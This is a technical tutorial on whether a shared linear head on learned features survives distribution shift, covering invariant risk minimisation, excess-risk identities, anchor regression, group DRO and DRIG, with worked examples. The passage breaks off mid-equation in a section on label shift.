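# One linear head for many environments: when a shared predictor on learned features survives distribution shift

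## Encoders, heads, environments and shifts

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. The standard example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels stand in desert, so the network can reach a low training error by using the background colour, green for cow and beige for camel. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

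This is a thought experiment, but Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, had already found real cases. A commercial image tagger gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for an animal on a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two photographs of cows by the sea. They then measured the effect with images from camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in one spot. They trained a network on images from ten locations and tested it on images from other days at those locations and from nine new locations. The share of images with a wrong top label rose from 19.06% at the familiar locations to 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled, so the background probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The network and its error levels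 are long out of date.

Arjovsky and colleagues start their remedy from how people store data. Suppose cows stand on pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. Keeping the two collections separate, instead of shuffling them together, preserves this difference. It shows that the link between cows and grass varies from place to place, which is a reason to distrust it.

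The network can be split into two parts. The early part turns a picture into a list of numbers, which may track grass, horns or leg length, and the last step takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Is there one set of weights that is best in both countries? If not, how much worse are the predictions from a single set than those from the best set for each country? Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) ask nearly the same thing in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a survey of models that adjust to their context, when they ask whether a single predictor can work reliably across sites, cohorts and time.

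### The terms

The early part is the *encoder*, a function φ that maps an input x to a vector of features φ(x). Many papers call the encoder the representation. The *head* is a vector w with one weight per feature, and it gives the score wᵀφ(x). Papers often call the head a classifier, and Arjovsky and colleagues do so even when the task is to predict a number rather than a class.

An *environment* is a setting where somebody collects data, such as a country, hospital, camera or year. Each environment e has its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, and E_e denotes an average over that distribution. The *risk* of a model in environment e, written R_e, is its expected loss there. For a given encoder, the head with the lowest risk in e is that environment's *best head*, w_e. A *shared head* is one that a developer uses in every environment, whether or not it is best in any of them.

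Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools all the examples and minimises their average loss, ignoring which environment each came from. *Out-of-distribution risk* is expected loss in environments absent from training. Arjovsky and colleagues define it as a worst case, the largest R_e over a stated set of environments, so it depends heavily on which environments the set includes. Their set includes every experimental condition one could observe or imagine, such as switching off the Sun.

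### The best head under squared loss

With squared loss the best head has a formula. Hold the encoder fixed and write φ for φ(x), so that the loss on one example is (y − wᵀφ)². Let Σ_e = E_e[φφᵀ] be the matrix of average products between pairs of features, and let c_e = E_e[φy] be the vector of average products between each feature and the label. Expanding the square gives

R_e(w) = E_e[y²] − 2wᵀc_e + wᵀΣ_e w.

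As a function of w this is a bowl, and its bottom lies where the gradient 2Σ_e w − 2c_e equals zero. That condition is the *normal equations*, Σ_e w = c_e. If Σ_e has an inverse, exactly one head satisfies them:

w_e = Σ_e⁻¹c_e.

With a single feature, this is the ratio E_e[φy] / E_e[φ²]. If Σ_e has no inverse, for instance because one feature duplicates another, several heads tie for best, and they all make the same predictions in that environment. The formula has no intercept, but a developer can add one by including a feature that always equals 1.

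An environment affects its best head only through Σ_e and c_e, so two environments that share both have the same best head, even if they differ in every other respect. Estimating Σ_e requires no labels, so unlabelled pictures from a new country are enough. The difficulty usually comes from c_e, which does require labels.

### Changes in the data and changes in the encoder

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes while p(y|x), the distribution of the label given the input, stays the same. Under *label shift*, the distribution of the labels changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example of label shift. Somebody trains a pneumonia detector in August, on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and is still using it in January during an outbreak. Pneumonia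 causes the same symptoms as before, but a patient with a cough is now much more likely to have it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough. The probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia is then about 0.8% at a prevalence of 0.1%, and about 30% at a prevalence of 5%.

The third case is a change in p(y|x), which many papers call concept shift. The categories overlap, as in the cough example, because label shift normally changes p(y|x) too. Which shift to expect depends partly on what causes what, as Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) discussed in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. Covariate shift fits problems where the inputs cause the label, and label shift fits problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

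Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with over 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in p(y|x) were the most prevalent kind, although benchmarks implicitly concentrate on covariate shift. In the camera-trap data, the overall mix of species was similar at old and new locations, so Beery and colleagues doubted that a change in label frequencies explained their gap.

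Covariate shift can be a problem for a shared linear head, even though the relation between input and label stays the same. With one feature φ and y = φ² exactly, the best coefficient is 3/4 if φ is uniform between 0 and 1, and 3/2 if φ is uniform between 0 and 2. A straight line through the origin can't match the curve everywhere, so the best fit depends on where the data lie.

Each definition above can refer to the raw input x or to the features φ(x), and a shift can satisfy it for one but not the other. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with points in a square centred on zero, where the label is 1 whenever the second coordinate is positive. All training points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and all later points lie in the other two. The rule that links x to y is the same throughout.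 But if the encoder keeps only the first coordinate, a negative value always goes with label 1 in training and label 0 later, so a rule that was perfect in training gets every later point wrong. The first coordinate has the same distribution both times, so comparing the features alone would not reveal the problem. This happens because an encoder that merges several inputs into one feature value also averages their labels, and that average depends on how common each input is in the environment. Only an invertible encoder avoids this problem for every pair of environments.

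The size of a change in p(y|x) is also undefined for inputs that occur in only one environment, as Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, whose theory covers both raw inputs and learned features. If one country has no beaches, its data can't determine the probability of "cow" given a beach. The best heads can still be compared even if the two environments share no feature values, because each w_e is computed from averages within its own environment. However, any agreement between them then depends on linear extrapolation.

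In all of these cases the data change while φ stays fixed. A developer can also change φ while the data stay the same, for example by training the encoder further. If every feature doubles, the weights of the best head halve in every environment, even though the distribution of x and y has not changed. If the old head is kept, every score doubles. In practice the two kinds of change can occur together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) contrasts linear probing, which freezes a pretrained encoder and trains only the head, with fine-tuning, which trains both. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of unfamiliar inputs, and the head is fitted to the changed features. A failure on new data can therefore come partly from the change in the data and partly from the change in the encoder.

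### An example with three equations

A *structural equation model* describes how data is generated, using one equation per variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and its own random noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another, and the causes never form a loop. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations, which produces a new environment. It may set a variable to a constant or only increase the noise.

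The running example has a cause X1, a label Y and an effect X2, and all the noises have mean zero:

- X1 = noise of variance s²
- Y = X1 + noise of variance σ²
- X2 = Y + noise of variance τ²

It comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, who give s² and σ² a common value and set τ² to 1; separate symbols make it possible to move one at a time. The encoder does nothing here, so the features are X1 and X2 themselves. The average products are E[X1²] = s², E[X1X2] = s² and E[X2²] = s² + σ² + τ², and with the label they are E[X1Y] = s² and E[X2Y] = s² + σ². Solving the normal equations gives

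w_e = ( τ²/(σ² + τ²), σ²/(σ² + τ²) ).

X1 and X2 can be seen as two noisy readings of Y, with noise variances σ² and τ², so the noisier reading gets the smaller weight.

Suppose environments A and B both have τ² = 1, with s² = σ² = 10 in A and s² = σ² = 20 in B.

| Features | Best head in A | Its risk in A | Best head in B | Its risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| X2 alone | 20/21 | 0.95 | 40/41 | 0.98 |
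| X1 and X2 | (1/11, 10/11) | 0.91 | (1/21, 20/21) | 0.95 |

Only the encoder that keeps just X1 has the same best head in both environments, but it is also by far the worst predictor in both. With both features, ERM on an equal mixture of A and B gives the head (1/16, 15/16), which puts nearly all its weight on X2 and is best in neither environment. Yao and colleagues call fits of this kind "phantom populations" because they describe an average group that doesn't exist.

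All the shifts from the previous section appear here. With X2 as the only feature, A and B differ by pure label shift. X2 is always Y plus noise of variance 1, but the variance of Y rises from 20 to 40, so the best coefficient changes. With X1 as the only feature, p(y|x) changes too, because the variance of the noise around X1 doubles. But the average of Y given X1 is still X1, so under squared loss the best coefficient stays at 1.

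If σ² stays at 10 and only s² rises, from 10 to 20, the change is a covariate shift for an encoder that keeps both features. The best head stays at (1/11, 10/11) because s² does not appear in the formula for w_e. If the encoder drops X1, the same change in s² moves the best coefficient on X2 from 20/21 to 30/31. This is a milder case of the point Johansson and colleagues make about non-invertible encoders.

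Arjovsky and colleagues allow interventions that set X2 to any value. If X2 is set to a million, the ERM head predicts about 937,500, while the labels are rarely more than 20 from zero. Over their whole set of environments, the head (1, 0), which ignores X2, is the only predictor with finite out-of-distribution risk. But someone confident of meeting only environments like A and B has little reason to choose it, since the ERM head's risk stays below 1 in both.

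*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the example into a test problem called "regression from causes and effects", which uses vectors instead of single numbers and three environments with variances of 0.1, 1.5 and 2.

### Where the question came from

The question grew out of causal inference. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, searched for the direct causes of a variable by testing which sets of predictors keep the same relation to it across environments. They linked the idea to what the economist Trygve Haavelmo, in 1944, called autonomy, meaning that one equation of a system can change while the others stay the same. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf, Turner and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, applied the idea to prediction on new tasks by assuming covariate shift for only a subset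 of the variables and predicting from that subset. Both methods choose among already measured variables. This is awkward for photographs, where the variables are pixels, which do not cause the objects they show. Instead of choosing variables, Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder under the constraint that one head be best in every training environment, and called the method invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

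## What one fixed head costs when the data change

IRM requires one head to be the best in every training environment. Whether this requirement is worthwhile depends on how far a head's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss in environments where it is not the best. For squared loss, this excess can be calculated exactly.

The *excess risk* of a head w in environment e is R_e(w) − R_e(w_e), its expected loss minus that of the environment's best head. The normal equations give c_e = Σ_e w_e. Putting this into the earlier formula for the risk gives

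R_e(w) = E_e[y²] − 2wᵀΣ_e w_e + wᵀΣ_e w.

At w = w_e this equals E_e[y²] − w_eᵀΣ_e w_e, and subtracting leaves

R_e(w) − R_e(w_e) = (w − w_e)ᵀΣ_e(w − w_e).

Since Σ_e = E_e[φφᵀ], the right-hand side is also the average of ((w − w_e)ᵀφ)², the squared gap between the two heads' predictions.

Heads with very different weights can therefore be equally good. Suppose two heads differ only in the weight they give a feature that responds to snow. In a country where it never snows, the feature stays at zero, so the difference has no effect until someone uses the heads on winter pictures from elsewhere. If a head differs from the best head for environment e along a direction u, its mean squared error rises by the square of the difference times E_e[(uᵀφ)²]. For features with mean zero, this expectation is their variance along u. A feature that is always 5 has no variance, but a wrong weight on it still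 adds error because it shifts every prediction.

*On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) uses the simplest case, where Σ_e is the identity matrix and the excess risk is the squared distance between the two heads. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) allows different matrices for the training data and the later data, but assumes that one head is best for both. All the excess risk then comes from estimation error, which can still be large. If a feature barely varies in training, its weight is hard to estimate, and a small error in that weight greatly increases the risk once the feature starts to vary. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) treats the linear model as an approximation and defines the best coefficients by their risk on the later data. Those coefficients can change when the input distribution does, as in the earlier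 example with y = φ², and more training data from the old environment cannot remove the resulting excess risk.

### Logistic loss

For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is logistic loss. The head turns its score into a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀφ)), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. If a finite best head exists, the gradient is zero there, and a Taylor expansion around it gives

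R_e(w) − R_e(w_e) ≈ ½(w − w_e)ᵀH_e(w − w_e), with H_e = E_e[p(1 − p)φφᵀ].

H_e is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the risk, with p computed from w_e. Under squared loss the Hessian is 2Σ_e, and the same expansion gives the exact identity. The new factor p(1 − p) is ¼ when p is ½ and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, so disagreement increases the risk most on examples where the best head's p is near ½.

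The formula is accurate only when the two heads are close. For example, if a head has only an intercept and half of a clinic's patients are ill, the best intercept is 0. An intercept of 1 predicts a 73% chance of illness for every patient. Its excess risk is 0.120, and the formula gives 0.125. An intercept of 4 predicts a 98% chance for everyone. Its excess risk is 1.33, but the formula gives 2. The formula errs on the safe side in this example because it overestimates the excess risk. More generally, p(1 − p) never exceeds ¼, so (w − w_e)ᵀΣ_e(w − w_e)/8 is an upper limit on the excess risk however far apart the heads are.

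### What pooling does

Suppose a developer pools data from environments A and B, in shares π_A and π_B, and fits one head by squared loss. The average products add up in the same shares, so the normal equations become

(π_AΣ_A + π_BΣ_B) w = π_AΣ_A w_A + π_BΣ_B w_B.

The pooled head is thus a matrix-weighted average of the two best heads. If w_A and w_B are equal, the pooled head equals them, whatever the shares. With more environments, the average has more terms.

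With a single feature, the pooled head is a weighted average of the environments' best heads, and the environment where the feature is larger gets more weight. With several features, the pooled head can put weight on a feature that neither environment's best head uses. Let two features have mean square 1 everywhere, with average product 0 in A and 0.5 in B, and let the best heads be (0, 0) in A and (1, 0) in B. An equal mixture then gives the pooled head (7/15, 2/15). The second weight is positive because the second feature partly stands in for the first in B.

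A pooled head may be good enough in every environment even if it isn't the best head for any of them. In the earlier example, where X1 is a cause of the label and X2 is an effect, ERM gave the head (1/16, 15/16), which lies between the best heads for A and B. By the identity, its excess risk is only about 0.009 in A and 0.005 in B.

### The running example after a shift

The trouble starts when τ², the noise in X2, changes. Substituting the three equations into the prediction error gives the risk of any head (a, b):

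(1 − a − b)²s² + (1 − b)²σ² + b²τ².

In environment A, s² = σ² = 10 and τ² = 1, and the best head is (1/11, 10/11). Suppose τ² then rises to 100, as if a precise instrument had become an imprecise one. The best head is now (10/11, 1/11), with the two weights swapped, but the fixed head keeps its old weights.

| Head | Risk at τ² = 1 | τ² = 12 | τ² = 100 | τ² = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/11, 10/11), best at τ² = 1 | 0.91 | 10 | 82.7 | 826.5 |
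| (10/11, 1/11), best at τ² = 100 | 8.27 | 8.36 | 9.09 | 16.5 |
| (1, 0), X1 only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The old head's excess risk after the shift is 82.7 − 9.09, or 73.6. To check this with the identity, note that the old head differs from the new best one by (−9/11, 9/11). After the shift Σ_e has rows (10, 10) and (10, 120), and

(81/121) × (10 − 20 + 120) = (81/121) × 110 ≈ 73.6.

The factor 110 is the mean square of X2 − X1, the direction along which the heads disagree. Before the shift, at τ² = 1, it was 11. Using the post-shift head there would therefore add a tenth as much error, 7.36.

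A developer with labels from the new environment could refit the head and recover the whole 73.6. Without those labels, it is harder to choose between the old head and (1, 0), which uses only the cause. The old head does better while τ² is below 12, so switching to (1, 0) helps only after a fairly large shift.

### Robust to what?

A head is *robust* to a stated set of environments if its worst risk over that set is low. In the running example, a fixed head's risk rises with τ², or stays constant if b = 0. If τ² can reach at most 100, the worst case is always τ² = 100, and the best worst-case head is the one fitted to that environment, about (0.909, 0.091), which still uses X2 a little. For a general upper limit T, the best head is (T/(10 + T), 10/(10 + T)), with a worst risk of 10T/(10 + T). As T grows, the head approaches (1, 0) and its worst risk approaches 10, but for any finite T it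 is slightly better to keep X2.

A head prepared for a large shift does worse than the ordinary one if the shift never comes. At τ² = 1, the head prepared for τ² = 100 has a risk of 8.27, about nine times that of the ordinary head. With a limit of T = 10, the head is (½, ½), which has a risk of 2.75 at τ² = 1 and at most 5 anywhere within the limit. Choosing T requires a judgement about how large τ² could become, and the training data may not settle it.

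Bühlmann (2018) describes the unbounded case in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*. If the set contains every environment that neither acts directly on the label nor changes how its causes produce it, the linear predictor with the lowest worst-case squared risk is the causal one, which is (1, 0) in the running example.

This recommendation can be useless. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) treats Steve Horvath's epigenetic clock, which predicts a person's age from chemical marks on DNA, as a typical linear age predictor. The clock performs well on many outside cohorts, though less well on some ethnic groups absent from its training data. The marks do not cause age; if anything, age causes them. Every feature is therefore in the same position as X2, and a head protected against unlimited shifts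 in all of them would give each a weight of zero and predict the same age for everyone. The clock is useful presumably because real populations differ by limited amounts.

### Anchor regression

For mean shifts, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turned bounded robustness into a general method. Their *anchor* is a variable that affects the system without being affected by it, such as a label for the laboratory or the time period an example came from. Take the residual r = y − wᵀφ, and let m be the average residual in the example's environment. With such labels as the anchor, the method minimises

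E[(r − m)²] + γE[m²].

At γ = 1 the two terms add up to ordinary squared loss. A larger γ puts extra weight on systematic errors, where a head predicts too high in one laboratory and too low in another.

Their main theorem assumes a linear structural equation model and shows that, for every head, the penalised loss equals the head's worst squared error over a set of shifts. A shift adds a vector v to the equations, and the set contains every v with vvᵀ ⪯ γME[AAᵀ]Mᵀ. Here A is the anchor, M is the matrix through which it enters the equations, and ⪯ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The shifts can only lie in directions in which the anchor already moves the variables, and γ limits their size. Equivalently, the method finds the best head for an imagined environment in which the anchor's effects are √γ times as large.

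In their example the anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden cause, and every noise has variance 1. The equations are X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise. The causal coefficient on X is 1, but least squares gives 5/3 because X also carries information about H. Later data replace A with a constant shift t. The equations give these errors:

| Method | Coefficient | Squared error at t = 0 | At t = √5 |
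|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the anchor's effect (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 5/3 | 3.22 | 5.44 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 9/7 | 4.02 | 4.43 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts up to √5, about 2.24, and no other coefficient has a lower worst-case error in that range. The causal coefficient has lower error than the γ = 5 coefficient only beyond a shift of about 3.5, and it protects only against shifts in X. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift acts on H, and the causal coefficient does worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift size they plot.

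The penalty depends only on environment averages, so it cannot detect a difference in variance. In the running example every variable has mean zero in both A and B, so m is zero for every head and anchor regression returns the ERM head whatever γ is. This limits what the method can learn from the training data, but in the later data a mean shift and a variance shift can do equal harm. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) shows that a fixed linear predictor's squared loss is exactly quadratic in the size of a mean shift. Adding a constant δ to X2 raises the risk of (a, b) by b²δ², so a constant of about 9.95 raises the old head's risk as much as changing τ² from 1 to 100 does.

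### Training on the worst environment

A developer can also minimise the largest risk among the training environments without using a causal model. This is a form of *distributionally robust* training, often called group DRO. The general objective is the largest value of R_e(w) − r_e over these environments, where each r_e is a fixed baseline, possibly zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that minimising the largest value of R_e(w) − r_e amounts to reweighting the environments. The problem is the same as minimising a number M subject to R_e(w) − r_e ≤ M for every e. Each constraint has a multiplier λ_e ≥ 0, and under standard regularity conditions the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero at the solution. Since the baselines r_e are constants, the gradient of the weighted sum of risks Σ_e λ_eR_e(w) is also zero there. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero shows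 that the multipliers add up to 1. With a fixed encoder and squared loss, each risk is convex in w, so the solution minimises the weighted sum. The worst-case head is therefore a pooled head with shares λ_e, and it is again a matrix-weighted average of the environments' best heads.

This protects against any mixture of the training environments, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) sets out. A head's risk on a mixture is a weighted average of its risks on the training environments, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Under squared loss, the protection extends slightly further, to any environment whose average products match those of a mixture. For example, an environment with s² = σ² = 15 and τ² = 1 gives every head the same risk as an equal mixture of A and B.

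Worst-case training has no guarantee outside mixtures of the training environments, and there it can do worse than ERM. Every head has at least as much risk in B as in A, so worst-case training on the two puts all the weight on B and returns the head (1/21, 20/21), which relies on X2 even more than the ERM head does. If τ² then rises to 100 in A, this head's risk there is about 90.7.

Reweighting can still help when the training environments are the ones that matter. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give the example of a linear classifier for a majority and a minority group. Ordinary training classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while worst-case training classified 83% and 82% correctly. They also extend the reweighting result to non-convex losses. For these losses, the worst-case solution need not be a minimum of the weighted loss,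 but they argue that for practical purposes an efficient worst-case algorithm differs little from training on a well-chosen mixture.

If one environment has bad cameras, its risk is high under every head. With zero baselines, it can dominate training, making the other environments worse for small gains in that one. Setting each baseline r_e to the best risk attainable in its environment makes the objective the worst excess risk. Suppose two training environments both have σ² = 10, but one has τ² = 1 and the other τ² = 100. Zero baselines give the head (10/11, 1/11), with risks of 8.27 and 9.09. Using the best risks as baselines gives a head of about (0.71, 0.29), with risks of 5.16 and 13.3, each 4.25 above the best possible. Both heads are "robust", and the choice between them depends on whether high error is more tolerable where the task is harder. Słowik and Bottou recommend computing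 the best attainable risks first, since no shared head can lower one that is already unacceptable.

All of this concerns expected losses. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that worst-case training helped little with networks large enough to fit every training example. Once the average training loss is near zero, the worst group's loss is too, and the failures appear only on new examples. Strong regularisation or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on the tasks they tried.

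### Going beyond the training environments

Positive weights on the training environments can only produce mixtures of them, so representing shifts beyond those mixtures requires negative weights. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* explicitly allows negative weights, on the assumption that later shifts resemble the differences between training environments but may be larger. Negative weights can imply negative probabilities, so an extrapolated environment may not exist.

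*Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) develops a version for linear models that also uses differences in variance. Its method, DRIG, minimizes the risk in a reference environment, the one with the smallest noise, plus γ times the average extra risk of the training environments over it. Suppose the training environments have τ² = 1 and τ² = 5, with equal weight and s² = σ² = 10 in both. The objective is (1 − γ/2) times the risk in the first plus γ/2 times the risk in the second. At γ = 1 this is ERM, and at γ = 2 it is worst-case training. Above 2 the first weight is negative, and the method returns the best head for τ² = 1 + 2γ, which is outside the training range. To prepare for τ² = 100, a developer would set γ = 49.5 and get the head (10/11, 1/11). Shen and colleagues prove a matching guarantee for all noise up to the extrapolated level. Without data from the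 new environment, they leave γ to be chosen from domain knowledge.

The training environments also determine the direction in which DRIG extrapolates. A and B differ in s² and σ² but share τ², so training DRIG on them protects against still larger values of s² and σ². Raising γ moves more weight onto X2, the feature that fails when τ² changes, and at γ = 5 DRIG returns (1/36, 35/36).

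## When the best heads agree

For a given encoder, a shared head has no excess risk in any environment if it is a best head in all of them. Papers use "invariance" for this condition and for two related ones, but the three do not always hold at the same time.

### Three conditions

- *Conditional invariance*: the distribution of the label given the features, p(y|φ), is the same in every environment.
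- *Mean invariance*: the average label given the features, E_e[Y|φ], is the same in every environment.
- *Head agreement*: one head w is a best head in every environment. Under squared loss this means that Σ_e w = c_e for every e.

Conditional and mean invariance compare environments only at feature values that occur in both. If two countries have no feature values in common, both conditions hold trivially, but their best linear heads can still differ.

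Conditional invariance implies mean invariance, because a distribution determines its average. The reverse fails in the running example with X1 as the only feature, since the average label given X1 stays the same from A to B while the noise around it grows. With yes-or-no labels, coded as 1 and 0, the average label is the probability of a 1, so the two conditions are equivalent.

Whether mean invariance produces a shared best head depends on the loss and on which heads the developer allows. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove that if any function of the features counts as a head, then under squared or logistic loss one head is best in every environment exactly when mean invariance holds. This is because an unrestricted head's prediction can be set separately at each feature value. The best prediction is the average label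 under squared loss and the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), under logistic loss, where p is the probability of a 1. If p is 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite and no best head exists. For such cases Kamath and colleagues require only that, for any margin however small, some single head comes within that margin of the lowest risk in every environment. Other losses need other conditions. Under absolute error, for example, the best prediction is the median label, which can change while the mean stays the same.

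A linear head uses the same few weights for all its predictions. The normal equations are equivalent to E_e[φ(Y − wᵀφ)] = 0, so w is best in e when the product of its error and each feature averages to zero. The errors can be positive at some feature values and negative at others as long as these averages are zero, so mean invariance and agreement between linear heads can each hold without the other. In the following examples, Z is a single normal feature with mean zero, any noise is independent of Z, and the head includes an intercept.

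| Label | What changes | Conditional invariance | Mean invariance | Head agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z + noise | variance of Z | yes | yes | yes |
| Z + noise | variance of the noise | no | yes | yes |
| Z³ | variance of Z | yes | yes | no |
| Z + a(Z² − 1), with Z of variance 1 | a | no | no | yes |

### When the mean is linear

Suppose that E_e[Y|φ] = βᵀφ in every environment, with the same β. Averaging the label at each feature value first, and then averaging over the features, gives

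c_e = E_e[φY] = E_e[φ E_e[Y|φ]] = E_e[φφᵀ]β = Σ_e β.

So β satisfies the normal equations in every environment. If Σ_e is invertible, β is the only best head in e; otherwise it ties for best. The proof's only assumption about the feature distribution is that the averages are finite. β therefore remains a best head even if features become rarer, more spread out or more correlated, or if the noise changes size or shape.

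For logistic loss, the log-odds have to be linear in the features instead. If the probability of a 1 given φ is p = 1/(1 + exp(−βᵀφ)) in every environment, then p − Y averages to zero at every feature value, so the gradient of the risk at β, E_e[(p − Y)φ], is zero. Logistic risk is convex in the weights, so β is again a best head in every environment.

A converse holds for squared loss. Proposition 4.1 of *Models as Approximations I* (2014) states that, for distributions that share one mean function, the best linear fit depends on the feature distribution if and only if that function is nonlinear. The reason is easy to see with one feature and an intercept. If all the data lie at two feature values, the best line passes through the average label at each. If every pair of values gives the same line, then all the averages lie on that line.

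This claim covers all feature distributions taken together, and the best heads for particular environments can agree even when the mean is curved. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the case Y = X², where X is normal with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments. The average of X·Y is E[X³] = 0, so without an intercept the best slope is zero in every environment. The heads agree, but they predict zero for every input even though X determines Y completely. With an intercept, the heads differ between environments because the best intercept equals the variance of X.

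Statisticians often treat feature values as fixed and ignore the distribution they came from. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls this "perilous" when the model is wrong, because the best slope and intercept then depend on that distribution. According to *Models as Approximations II* (2016), every real model is misspecified to some degree.

A small misspecification does limited harm, though. The shared mean can be written as βᵀφ + h(φ), where h is its gap from the linear function βᵀφ. The normal equations give w_e − β = Σ_e⁻¹E_e[φh], which is the best linear head for predicting h from the features in e. The excess risk of β in e is the mean square of that head's predictions, which cannot exceed E_e[h²]. If |h| ≤ δ over some range of features, the risk of β is within δ² of the best linear head's risk in every environment whose features stay in that range.

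### One curve with different best lines

Let Y = Z³ in every environment, and let Z be normal with mean zero and a variance s² that differs between environments. Conditional invariance holds because Z fully determines Y by the same rule in each one. The two averages in the normal equation are E[Z²] = s² and E[ZY] = E[Z⁴] = 3s⁴, so the best slope is 3s², which is 3 at s = 1 and 12 at s = 2. The best intercept is zero in both cases by symmetry.

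At s = 1, the best line has a slope of 3 and a risk of 6. Using the slope of 12 from s = 2 instead adds an excess risk of (12 − 3)² × 1 = 81, for a total of 87. Predicting zero for everyone would give a risk of only 15.

*GRIT*, a paper by Bai, Currie and colleagues on removing unreliable directions from features, gives a version in which Z is distributed symmetrically over the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a share t of the data has |Z| = 2. The best slope for Y = Z³ is then (1 + 15t)/(1 + 3t), which is 2.5 at t = 0.2 and 3.4 at t = 0.5. Every environment contains the same four values, so the slopes differ only because of how common each value is, not because of extrapolation.

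In both versions the best slope is an average of Z², weighted toward its larger values. In the normal case it grows without limit as s increases, but with four values it stays between 1 and 4, so one slope can be a reasonable compromise. A slope of 3 misses Z³ by exactly 2 at each of the four values, so its excess risk is at most 4 for every t.

A developer who can change the encoder can do better by outputting Z³ instead of Z. A head of 1 then predicts perfectly in every environment. Kamath and colleagues prove a general form of this. If an unrestricted head is best in every environment, a new encoder can output that head's prediction as its only feature. The linear head 1 is then also best in every environment, because if another multiple of the prediction had a lower risk in one of them, the same multiple of the original head would have beaten the original head there. So if the developer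 can choose any encoder, restricting the heads to linear ones loses none of the shared predictors. It does add some, and Kamath and colleagues build an example from two yes-or-no features in which an added predictor misleads training.

### Different curves with the same best line

Let Z be standard normal in every environment, and let Y = Z + a(Z² − 1), where a varies. The average label is zero because E[Z²] = 1. The average of Z·Y is 1 + a(E[Z³] − E[Z]) = 1. The best slope is therefore 1 and the best intercept is 0 for every a.

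The curves themselves can be very different. At Z = 2, the label is 5 if a = 1 and −1 if a = −1, while the shared line predicts 2 in both cases. The line has a risk of 2a², and refitting it in either environment does not lower that risk. If the encoder also outputs Z², the best head puts weight a on the new feature and predicts perfectly, but it differs between environments. Whether the best heads agree therefore depends on the encoder, and adding features can reveal a difference that was previously hidden.

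The agreement also depends on the distribution of Z. If the mean of Z moves from 0 to 1 while its variance stays at 1, the best slope becomes 1 + 2a, which is 3 for a = 1 and −1 for a = −1. A developer who tested only on data centred at zero would see identical best heads in the two environments and have no warning that they would differ after the shift.

*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) distinguishes the two conditions when choosing among measured variables. Its method penalises linear evidence of disagreement between environments. A penalty of zero indicates that the selected variables have the same least-squares fit in every environment, but it does not imply mean invariance.

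### Label shift and the intercept

In the pneumonia example, prevalence rose from 0.1% to 5% while the disease kept causing the same symptoms. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of disease given the features are the log-odds of the prevalence plus log(p(φ|1)/p(φ|0)). Label shift changes only the first term, so it adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds. The constant is log(0.05/0.95) − log(0.001/0.999), or about 3.96, which raised a coughing patient's probability of pneumonia from about 0.8% to about 30%.

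A linear head can represent this exactly if the log-odds are linear in the features. That happens when the features in each class are Gaussian, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix S. The quadratic terms of the two densities cancel, which leaves

log-odds = log(η/(1 − η)) + (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀS⁻¹φ − ½(μ₁ᵀS⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀS⁻¹μ₀),

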